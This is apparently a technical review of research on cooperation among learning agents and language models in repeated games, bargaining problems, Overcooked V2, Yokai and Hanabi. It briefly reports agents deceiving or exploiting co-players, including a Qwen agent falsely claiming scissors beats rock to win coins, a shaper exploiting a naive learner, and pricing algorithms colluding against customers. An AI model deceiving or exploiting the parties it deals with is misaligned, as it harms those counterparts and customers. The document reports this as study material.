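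The fixed length of the games may become a problem with more capable agents, because cooperation can unravel when players know which round is the last. Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. Larger models can take the final round into account. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models in repeated games. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth.

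Cooperation is not guaranteed in theory either. Weis and colleagues proved that PPI has equilibria under certain continuity conditions. At an equilibrium, no agent can improve its model's predictions of the games the agents currently play by adjusting the model slightly or, if agents may choose randomly between models, by changing it in any way. Two agents that train only with each other and always defect can be at an equilibrium. Their models correctly predict every game, and because neither agent ever cooperates, a false prediction that the other would not respond to cooperation is never corrected.

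Alexander Meulemans, a co-author of the paper, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce these dynamics with a mixed pool and standard algorithms such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train language models. GRPO samples a group of attempts and makes the choices in those that earn above-average reward more likely. The agents in the experiment were small recurrent networks, although VentureBeat described the experiment as training a language model. Two other research teams have trained language models in similar games, but neither used a pool of random fixed policies.

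### Training language models for their own reward

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested whether language models would keep cooperating when each trained for its own reward. The experimenters used GRPO and self-play to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it.
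- **Split No-Comm**, where players divide several kinds of item without sending messages. Each player knows how much the other values every item.
- **Trust-and-Split**, where players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The winning hand makes each coin worth 10 to its holder, and the losing hand makes it worth 1.

In Trust-and-Split, both players state how many coins they want. If their claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. The players earn the most in total if they report their hands honestly and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins. Each then averages 50 per round. If both always claim all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 with a winning hand and 5 with a losing one, for an average of 27.5.

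All the models learned to play greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their rewards started above the level of mutual defection but did not stay there during training. In Trust-and-Split, their messages about their hands were truthful, but they still claimed all the coins. The models' cooperative habits before training therefore did not prevent the usual result of independent learning.

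The experimenters then trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, with Advantage Alignment. This method gives each action the credit

*A*₁ + βγ*SA*₂

In this formula, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the action's advantages for the agent and the co-player, *S* is a discounted sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, and β sets the weight of the added term. The method encourages reciprocity by making generosity more likely when the agent has recently done well and less likely when it has done badly. For example, if βγ is 0.5 and a generous action has *A*₁ = −1 and *A*₂ = 2, the credit is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1 when *S* = 2, and −1 + 0.5 × (−2) × 2 = −3 when *S* = −2.

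The agent played half its training games against the current version of itself and half against saved earlier versions. The table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split over eight seeds.

| Co-player of the Advantage Alignment agent | Agent | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trained to maximise both players' total reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Trained to maximise its own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

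The agents cooperated with copies of themselves, took somewhat more than half from unconditional cooperators and lost little to greedy players. By comparison, unconditional cooperators earned 17.5 against greedy players, who earned 50.6.

Two of the eight training runs ended with greedy agents. If those two averaged 27.5 with their own copies, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The method also failed to transfer to another model, Olmo3 7B, without retuning, as all three runs became unstable and produced malformed answers. Training requires access to the co-player's advantages, though the finished agent can play without them.

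A smaller test with three seeds helps separate the effects of varied partners and Advantage Alignment. When the experimenters kept the saved earlier versions but removed the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every game. When they kept the term but removed the earlier versions, the agents still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and Trust-and-Split, but cooperation collapsed in Split No-Comm. Having several learned partners was therefore not enough to produce cooperation. Meulemans's suggestion about mixed pools could still hold, because an agent's earlier versions are probably much more alike than random fixed policies.

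### Training one language model to shape another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after each 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and maximised a co-player shaping return, which was its total reward over all five. The table shows the average reward per round after training, with five seeds for the pairs that included a shaper.

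| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with altered shaper payoff | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper's score of 3.96 means that it nearly always defected while the learner nearly always cooperated. The learner would have scored far higher by defecting.

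In chicken, each player prefers that the other give way, but both suffer a large loss if neither does. The shaper made the learner give way. In the stag hunt, the players earn most by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, while every pair with a shaper settled on stags. The same training objective therefore produced exploitation or mutual benefit, depending on the payoffs. The last row of the table comes from the cooperative version described earlier, in which the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

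The experimenters gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes in the current episode to check whether the similar count of past outcomes in the shaper's prompt explained the result. Both learners still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The extra information was not enough without a chance to learn from how the co-player changed across episodes.

### Meeting new co-players

The shaping experiments provide little evidence about cooperation with unseen co-players. The experimenters tested each shaper with the learner it had trained with. They also tried learners that initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, but trained a new shaper for each. These results show that the training method works with different learners, but they don't show whether one trained shaper can handle a learner it has never met.

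The Advantage Alignment agents met new co-players in Trust-and-Split, where they played with greedy and unconditionally cooperative agents that had trained separately from them, although they all came from the same Qwen model. The experimenters also froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against it. The new agent learned to cooperate because exploiting its co-player would not have increased its reward.

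GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with no special training for the game, did worse in the same test. With GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort set to low, a Qwen agent learned to take an increasing share of the reward. The Qwen agent sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. Its larger size did not prevent it from being exploited, although more reasoning might have exposed the lie.

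Deployed agents could meet many kinds of unfamiliar co-players. Affonso's tests included games between models from different developers and against fixed strategies. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed greatly between model generations, so experience with one version may be a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

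The mixed-pool agents of Weis and colleagues constantly met new fixed policies, but the learning agents that cooperated with each other had trained together. The Advantage Alignment agents also never met reciprocators from other training runs. Pairing agents from separate runs would be especially informative in games like Trust-and-Split, where the players may disagree about what counts as defection. For example, if a player with a losing hand asks for two coins, one agent might accept the claim while another punishes it.

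## Independently trained cooperators that disagree about what is fair

Two agents can each be willing to cooperate and still fail, because they have learned different bargains. The standard example is Bach or Stravinsky, also known as Battle of the Sexes. In the version taught in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a course unit, two friends each choose a concert without talking first. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather go together than apart. The Bach fan's reward comes first:

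| | Stravinsky fan chooses Bach | Stravinsky fan chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan chooses Bach** | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Bach fan chooses Stravinsky** | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |

Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both Nash equilibria. If each training run is equally likely to settle on either, agents that trained together average 1.5 each, while agents from separate runs choose different concerts half the time and average 0.75.

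### Why relabelling does not settle it

Other-play shuffles labels that are interchangeable under the rules of the game. The two concerts aren't interchangeable, because swapping them would turn the payoffs (2, 1) into (1, 2). Other-play therefore has nothing to shuffle and reduces to self-play. It also requires a single return to maximise, but each friend has a separate return. Maximising the sum wouldn't favour either concert, since the sum is 3 at both.

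The game does have a symmetry if the relabelling swaps the friends as well as the concerts. Under a rule that respects this symmetry, each friend goes to their own favourite with the same probability *x* and earns 3*x*(1 − *x*) on average. This average is at most 0.75, less than either friend would get by going along to the other's favourite. If they both followed a coin toss that both could see, each would average 1.5.

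In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call a game like this a bargaining problem. It has several equilibria that the players cannot improve on without making one of them worse off, and the players prefer different ones. The coin is an obvious compromise when the game is symmetric. In the paper's asymmetric version, the payoffs are (4, 1) if both players choose Bach and (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky. No relabelling leaves this game unchanged, even one that swaps the players.

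A designer could use a welfare function, which gives each pair of rewards a single score, to choose between the outcomes. The table compares three common welfare functions, with the highest score for each in bold.

| Welfare function | Both Bach (4, 1) | Both Stravinsky (2, 2) | Coin toss (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rewards | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
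| Product of the rewards | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

All three welfare functions are impartial, because swapping the players' rewards leaves the score the same, yet they recommend different outcomes. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when separately trained agents follow inconsistent welfare functions. Better training would not remove this disagreement because, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, choosing between such functions means choosing an axiom, not an optimiser.

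### Cross-play between agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues compared games that have one obvious way to cooperate (the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game) with games that have several (the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a new variant of the Coin Game). In the variant, two coins appear at a time. The players can take a "Cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "Disagreement" coin. Always taking Cooperation coins gives the highest total reward, but the rewards are more equal if the player who gains less sometimes takes a Disagreement coin.

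The agents learned by one of two methods, LOLA or approximate Markov tit-for-tat. LOLA anticipates the co-player's next update and has no explicit welfare function. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise a chosen welfare function, along with a punishment policy. The agent switches to the punishment policy when it detects that its co-player has stopped following its cooperative policy. Some agents maximised the sum of the rewards, and others maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

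Scoring these games with any single welfare function would have favoured one view of fairness over others. The researchers therefore scored each pair with whichever of the welfare functions in use gave it the highest score, where 0 meant failed cooperation and 1 meant the best possible result.

In the first two games, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores in cross-play fell slightly when both agents followed the same welfare function and fell steeply when they followed different ones. LOLA agents in Bach or Stravinsky settled on different concerts in different runs, so many pairs failed to coordinate even though no designer had given them conflicting norms.

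The table shows the scores of tit-for-tat agents in the new Coin Game. "Either" marks a flexible agent that accepts both welfare functions.

| First player's norm | Second player: sum | Second player: less inequality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement severely reduced cooperation in one arrangement (0.12) but did little harm in the reverse one (0.92). Presumably, cooperation breaks down when the player who gains less takes a Disagreement coin as fair compensation and the other player treats this as defection. In the reverse arrangement, the player who gains less never takes the compensation that the other would have allowed. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing moves that served an impartial welfare function.

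The experiments are better evidence of how much harm a disagreement does than of how often training produces one. The researchers chose the conflicting welfare functions, and in Bach or Stravinsky they discarded agents that were trained to maximise the sum of payoffs but learned the equal outcome. Nearly all LOLA agents in the new Coin Game learned a fairly equal division, so that game provides little evidence about disagreement between them.

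### Flexible agents and insistent ones

Each flexible agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the co-player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only if no welfare function in its set fits the co-player's behaviour. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no welfare function. In the new Coin Game, making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

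A co-player can exploit this flexibility by refusing to compromise. If it accepts only Stravinsky, a flexible agent will end up at Stravinsky every time. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the same tactic against an ordinary learner. If one friend always goes to Stravinsky, the other never earns anything by choosing Bach and learns to stop choosing it. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which agents that kept to their choice even when it earned them nothing forced learning agents to adapt to them.

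Stastny and colleagues argue that the tradeoff is unavoidable. Suppose the friends always go to Bach and neither can gain by changing policy. Then the Stravinsky fan cannot get more than 1 against the Bach fan's policy. But a flexible Bach fan would eventually follow an insistent Stravinsky fan to Stravinsky, where the Stravinsky fan gets 2. The Stravinsky fan would therefore do better by insisting, so always going to Bach would no longer be an equilibrium.

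Inflexible policies are also risky. The paper proves that when two agents have different norms and each forever punishes any departure from its own, both can earn no more than they could guarantee themselves against an adversary.

### Choosing an algorithm as a move in a game

A developer who expects to meet flexible agents has a reason to build an insistent one. In the original Bach or Stravinsky, suppose each developer chooses between an agent that insists on its own favourite and one that accepts either concert. Over many meetings, and ignoring the first few clashes, the average rewards are:

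| | Other agent insists | Other agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent insists** | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| **Agent is flexible** | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |

An agent does best to insist on its own view of what is fair if its co-player is flexible, and to be flexible if its co-player insists. Two flexible agents are therefore not at an equilibrium, and their developers face a new bargaining problem over whose agent gets to insist. If both developers choose at random, in equilibrium each chooses insistence a third of the time, so both agents insist and clash permanently in one case out of nine.

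In a learning game, each player is a developer, each move is a learning algorithm, and the payoff is the reward that the algorithm earns against the algorithms others have chosen. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2020 draft by Clifton and Riché from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, proposed using this game to judge agents that keep learning after deployment. A learning equilibrium is a pair of algorithms such that neither developer can gain by switching. Hu and colleagues' meta-equilibrium also concerned the choice of learning rules, but only for players who share a reward.

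It isn't enough for two algorithms to reach an equilibrium of the underlying game. For example, they might converge on tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma even though one developer could have earned more with an algorithm that manipulated how the other algorithm learned.

Clifton and Riché proved that a learning equilibrium can also maximise an agreed welfare function if each agent can verify whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. Under this algorithm, each agent spends a block of time learning the policy that maximises welfare and then using it. If the other deviates, the agent spends the next block punishing it and then returns to cooperation. The proof assumes that no early mistake permanently affects the average reward, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

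### Learning tit-for-tat

Agents usually see each other's actions but not the algorithms behind them. Learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) handles this with a statistical test. In the later version, which Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, describe, it works as follows:

1. The agent trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a punishment policy on the negative of the co-player's reward.
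2. It estimates how the co-player would act if it were also learning to maximise the sum. It separately fits an unrestricted model to what the co-player actually does.
3. After each episode, it calculates how much better or worse the cooperative model predicts the co-player's recent actions than the unrestricted model does. It repeats the calculation on many random resamples of those actions.
4. If the *q*th quantile of the results is below zero, it punishes for one episode. It also announces the punishment, so that the co-player does not mistake it for defection.

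With *q* = 0.95, the agent punishes only if about 95 per cent of the resamples count against the co-player. A higher *q* makes the agent slower to punish.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in ten repetitions of each experiment. Clifton and Riché built an exploiter that simulates the test and acts selfishly only when the simulation predicts that it will escape detection. Even when it was given *q*, the exploiter ended up cooperating. Against a naive selfish learner, L-TFT kept punishing, which greatly reduced its own payoff.

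They then treated the choice of *q* as a learning game lasting 4,000 steps. Mutual cooperation pays −1 per step in this prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection pays −2. One developer had to choose L-TFT, while the other could also choose an exploiter. These were the options that the two developers used at equilibrium, with the first developer's reward first:

| | Other chooses L-TFT, *q* = 0.55 | Other chooses exploiter, *q* = 0.95 |
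|---|---|---|
| **L-TFT, *q* = 0.95** | (−1.21, −1.06) | (−1.41, −0.98) |
| **L-TFT, *q* = 0.55** | (−1.28, −1.20) | (−0.91, −1.81) |

A patient test leaves an agent open to exploitation, while a sensitive one can make it punish cooperators by mistake. At the equilibrium, the first developer chooses the patient test 88 per cent of the time and the second chooses the exploiter 12 per cent of the time. These exact proportions are unreliable because the standard errors are as large as 0.1. Every pairing had reached mutual cooperation by the end of the game, so the exploiter gained only early on.

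### When developers choose different welfare measures

An L-TFT agent checks only whether its co-player is maximising the same welfare function as it is. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that maximises the sum of the rewards would expect Bach, while one that maximises the lower reward would expect Stravinsky. Each would punish the other for failing its test, even though both were trying to be fair. Clifton and Riché did not test this case, since all their agents maximised the sum, but it resembles the failure that Stastny and colleagues found a year later.

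Agents that share a welfare function can still mistake cooperation for defection. In the June draft, Clifton and Riché found that when two paths to a coin were equally good, an agent could interpret its co-player's choice of the other path as defection. They reduced the problem by training policies to choose more randomly.

They suggest that developers agree on a welfare function before deployment, or build agents that can bargain over one. Developers who agreed on a function would still have an incentive to cheat. L-TFT assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards, so a developer who could misreport its agent's rewards might shift the "fair" outcome in its favour.

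Shah and Marden (*On the Fragility of Efficiency*, 2026) show that a similar shift is possible inside a learning algorithm. They study rules that use only a player's own past actions and rewards. Under one well-known rule of this kind, the players usually end up maximising the sum of their rewards, but a player can make its own reward count twice in that sum by doubling one parameter of the rule. They also prove that for any such rule that maximises total reward, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to a different rule. This result does not apply to L-TFT because L-TFT observes the co-player and can punish it. Shah and Marden also suggest that robustness may require communication or coordination.

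Economists and computer scientists now study learning games in pricing, where cooperation between sellers means collusion against their customers. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), firms choose how fast their algorithms learn. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) lets each seller choose a type of pretrained policy and a rule for adapting it during play. Without adaptation, two independently trained Q-learners could earn less than under ordinary competition. Some equilibria were collusive when the sellers had equal costs. When costs were unequal, letting sellers choose their Q-learning policies strategically greatly reduced collusion, whereas earlier studies that gave both sellers the same set-up had found that it persisted. This fits the view that cooperation is harder in asymmetric games, though the sellers had no explicit norms to disagree about.

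The Center on Long-Term Risk's more recent work no longer assumes that developers will find an equilibrium. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), agents commit to bargaining procedures that may depend on each other's commitments. For example, one agent might accept no less than half unless it can prove that the other would settle for nothing. The agents need not share a notion of fairness, and they may commit to demands that add up to more than there is to divide.

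### Language models in Bach or Stravinsky

Language models have trouble with this game even when they play copies of themselves. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 141 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of Bach or Stravinsky. Two copies of the same model chose the same option an average of 47 per cent of the time, slightly less often than separate coin tosses would match. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, matched 68 per cent of the time. The average was 80 per cent when the players had no conflict over which option to match on. Across all the games in the benchmark, pairing different models lowered scores by an average of 6 points. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of a model coordinated well in most two-player games, but that open-weight models did worse than the Nash benchmark in Bach or Stravinsky.

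A model's record in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor predictor of the share it will demand. In Affonso's tests, models demanded between about a third and a half of the total in bargaining games, regardless of how cooperative they were.

Agents also reach some equilibrium much more easily than a particular one. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), language models played 200 rounds of Bach or Stravinsky with a cooperative plan in their prompts. By the last rounds, ordinary models always played one of the equilibria but never followed the plan. Models using the paper's method for reasoning about the co-player followed it 78.6 per cent of the time.

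Cobben and colleagues tested several remedies on six models. The most effective was telling the models that a trusted mediator had privately recommended an action to each player, which serves the same purpose as the shared coin. This raised the rate of socially best outcomes by 31 points across all the games. Messages and binding contracts helped less, and in chicken they increased crashes from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. When models learned that the other side would give way, they often went straight ahead.

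## Coding agents that write cooperative policies

The language models in the previous experiments chose each move as they played. A language model can also write a program that plays in its place. Chirra and colleagues tested whether these programs can cooperate with programs that other models, or other runs of the same model, wrote separately.

### A goal stated in words

A coding agent is a language model combined with a harness, software that lets the model edit files and run code. Chirra and colleagues used standard harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the model's weights stayed frozen. Each run works as follows:

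1. The model receives the rules of a game, a description of what each player can see and do, and a template for a policy. It has no access to the internet or to the game's source code.
2. It writes a policy as code and runs test games in which the policy plays with itself.
3. It revises the policy, logs the reason for each change, and keeps the version it expects to do best with strangers.
4. The run ends after two hours at most. The finished program then plays without further help from the model.

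The model's instructions are to maximize return with partners written by independent runs. If such partners count as learned policies, this is an other-play reward in the broad sense, E[*J*(π, ρ)]. But the model never sees another run's policies, so it can measure only the self-play return *J*(π, π), which the instructions describe as a check on basic competence.

Earlier methods build cooperation with unseen partners into the training signal. Other-play relabels the game for the partner, and Fictitious Co-Play trains the learner with a pool of partners, so relying on a private convention lowers the learner's score. A coding agent doesn't get this signal. In the driving game, "always keep left" would pass every test the agent could run, so it would have to infer from its instructions that a stranger may keep right.

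Without that goal, self-play can reward programs that depend on every agent running the same code. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model also writes and revises policies as code, but all agents run the same program, which takes the agent's number as an input. Because they share this program, it can make one agent clean while another gathers.

Chirra and colleagues tested the effect of the goal by telling the same models to maximise only the self-play return in Overcooked V2. More capable models then scored higher in self-play but lost more in cross-play. With the original goal, more capable models scored higher in cross-play. The two conditions also selected the final policy differently, using its measured score under the self-play goal and the model's own judgement under the original goal. Even so, the result suggests that capable models write compatible policies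 when they know the policies will face unfamiliar partners, and otherwise exploit private conventions.

### Overcooked V2

The original Overcooked is a weaker test of coordination than it seems. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more, also by self-play, that started their episodes from states recorded in games between agents from different training runs. Starting from the recorded states raised the average cross-play score from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, and from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring.

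Many failures in the original kitchens therefore came from unfamiliar situations, such as a plate in an odd place, rather than from incompatible conventions. Conventions probably still mattered in Coordination Ring, where players can circle in either direction and a 71-point gap remained.

In Overcooked V2, players need each other's information. The requested recipe varies, and in the test layouts some players cannot see it directly. A correct dish earns 20 and a wrong one loses 20. The six test layouts are of three types:

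- **Grounded Coordination** has a button that reveals the recipe for a cost of 5.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no button, but the players learn whether each delivery was correct. They can signal by moving or by putting objects on counters, and must settle what the signals mean during the game.
- **Demo Cook** has neither a button nor delivery feedback. A player who knows the recipe can show it by starting to cook.

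The table shows average inter-seed cross-play scores. The four coding agents use models from OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude), with six runs each.

| Method | Demo Cook Simple | Demo Cook Wide | Grounded Simple | Grounded Ring | Test-Time Simple | Test-Time Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 | 40 | −55 | −12 | −81 | −30 |
| Self-play with recorded states | 112 | 60 | −17 | −16 | −55 | −12 |
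| Other-play | 47 | 62 | 4 | −9 | −3 | −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1 | 13 | 46 | 6 | 6 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 174 | 162 | 129 | 133 | 155 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 197 | 193 | 130 | 130 | 168 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 191 | 211 | 137 | 150 | 155 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 196 | 203 | 134 | 130 | 172 | 218 |

In cross-play, all four coding agents scored at least 120 in every layout, while no earlier method scored more than 112 in any. In Demo Cook Simple, other-play agents scored 149 with their training partners but 47 in cross-play, while Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 200 with their own partners and 196 in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues ran two more pool-based methods. One scored 83 in Grounded Ring, and every other score from the two was 17 or lower.

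Other-play needs a list of symmetries, which depend on the layout, and Gessler and colleagues shuffled only the recipe ingredients. They note that their Fictitious Co-Play pool was fairly small. But the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored only between 22 and 95 even in self-play, so they had problems besides poor coordination with strangers.

### Yokai

Yokai is a cooperative card game that depends on tracking what a partner knows. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) presents a version built for AI agents, in which nine cards in three colours or sixteen in four lie face down. The players win if the cards of each colour form a connected group.

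On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either reveals a hint card or places a revealed one on a face-down card. A hint card can show several colours and, unlike a hint in Hanabi, does not have to be true. A player may end the game instead of taking a turn. If the players win, they score 5 points for each hint card still face down and 2 for each one revealed but not placed. Each placed hint card adds 1 point if it is correct and subtracts 1 if it is wrong.

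The players therefore gain by stopping early, but to do so they must infer the colours of cards they haven't seen. For example, if a partner looks at two cards and puts them side by side, the cards probably have the same colour. In the imperfect-memory version, players also have to remember the colours they have seen.

Each cell below gives the self-play score and then the cross-play score. A dash means that Chirra and colleagues list no score.

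| Method | 9 cards, perfect memory | 9 cards, imperfect memory | 16 cards, perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 / 1.6 | – | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| High-entropy self-play | 7.5 / 4.1 | – | – |
| Other-play | 6.6 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | – |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 / 2.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 / 4.7 | 4.9 / 4.3 | 6.3 / 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 6.1 / 4.2 |
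| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 / 7.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 8.2 / 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 7.1 / 6.9 | 8.4 / 8.0 |

Other-play did best among the older methods in Yokai, although it trails the other two specialised methods in Hanabi. Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that progress on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

With imperfect memory, other-play scored 0 even with its own training partners, so it had not learned the game. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 6.9 to 0 in that version is therefore little evidence about conventions. The nine-card game with perfect memory is a better comparison because every method learned to play it. GPT-6 Astra still beat other-play there, by 7.3 to 4.8 in cross-play.

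Human pairs averaged a score of 5.7 over 25 games with nine cards and imperfect memory. The best coding agents scored higher with each other, but nobody paired them with people.

### Conventions that change during the game

The agents trained with partner pools learned from reward how to adapt. A coding agent instead writes a rule, before play begins, for how to adapt, much as a human wrote the rule that drivers choose a side at random after a clash.

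In one of Claude Fable 5.1's policies for Test-Time Simple, the player who sees the recipe requests one of the two dishes by leaving markers on the middle and bottom counters. If the pot then stays empty for 20 steps, the player switches to a marker on the bottom counter only, and later to one on the middle counter only. The player also switches if the cook starts with the wrong ingredient after the signal has been in place for 10 steps. The player switches at most four times in a game.

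One of GPT-6 Astra's policies adapts in both roles. As the sender, it records what the cook makes after each signal and reuses the signals that worked. As the cook, if the signal changes during cooking, it treats the change as a correction, revises the meaning it assigns to the signal, and can set the unwanted dish aside instead of delivering it.

In one logged run in this layout, Claude Fable 5.1 prepared for unseen partners by writing several of its own. These were in effect a small partner pool, limited to partners the model could imagine. Some of them could not read its two-marker signal, so the model added a rule for switching signals and later checked that slow partners did not trigger the switch by mistake. After both changes, the policy scored 180 in self-play, but it still failed with a partner that communicated through the number of markers.

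Adaptation did not remove every mismatch. In Test-Time Wide, Claude Opus 5's policies scored 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play.

### Older models and single drafts

Earlier in the year, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* had found that leading language models failed to coordinate even in very simple games. The models showed little understanding of the underlying problem, reasoned badly about their partners, and made poor use of word meanings as common ground. According to Chirra and colleagues, the study tested older models such as GPT-5.2, and those that wrote policies had to do so in a single step, without test games.

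Chirra and colleagues also asked three newer models for single drafts in ten environments, to separate the effect of better models from that of repeated testing. GPT-6 Astra's drafts scored higher in cross-play than the best earlier reinforcement learning method in nine of the ten environments, so the model itself accounts for much of the improvement. Repeated testing usually helped too, as revised policies had higher average cross-play scores than single drafts in 25 of 30 comparisons.

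Revision raised GPT-5.6 Sol's cross-play score in Test-Time Wide from 101 to 202. The smaller gains and losses are less certain because each average comes from only six runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three models, scored 14 in Test-Time Wide with single drafts and 4 after revision. The high scores so far depend on very capable models.

### Hanabi with written conventions

Coding agents still score lower than the specialised methods in ordinary Hanabi. When given no conventions, the four strongest averaged between 18.7 and 19.5 in cross-play, compared with about 24 for high-entropy self-play and off-belief learning. Chirra and colleagues suspect it is hard to write code that draws the right inferences from a long history of hints and plays.

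Regular Hanabi players, however, often agree on conventions before they start, such as the written H-group conventions. Under these, players normally discard the "chop", their oldest card that no hint has touched, so a hint that focuses on that card may mean "save this". Giving agents such a text relaxes the zero-shot setting because the partners then share particular strategies, though they still never train together.

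Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents the Level 1 H-group conventions and tested the policies with two kinds of partner. One was the Will-Hanabi bot, which hobbyists developed and which follows these conventions. The other was the set of human stand-ins from AH2AC2, a challenge by Dizdarević and colleagues.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
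| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy self-play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 + conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra + conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
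| Hybrid (Astra) | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid (Fable) | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

With the written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored almost as well with the Will-Hanabi bot as the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05). The conventions did not help with the AH2AC2 bots, which do not follow them, and the average score with those bots fell slightly.

The models also learned moves from the text of the conventions that their policies rarely made otherwise. In a "finesse", a player hints at a card that cannot be played yet, and the next player infers that their own unseen card is the missing one and plays it. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's policies gave the required hint in 0.35 per cent of suitable situations without the conventions and in 43 per cent with them. Weaker models had trouble turning the text into code. GPT-5.6 Luna's two-player cross-play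 score fell from 13.19 to 0.93 when it received the conventions.

The hybrid in the last two rows combines a written policy with reinforcement learning. A recurrent network trains by high-entropy self-play, while an extra loss pulls it towards the coding agent's choices:

*L* = *L*_SP + λ*L*_CE, where *L*_CE = −E[log π(*a*_code | τ)]

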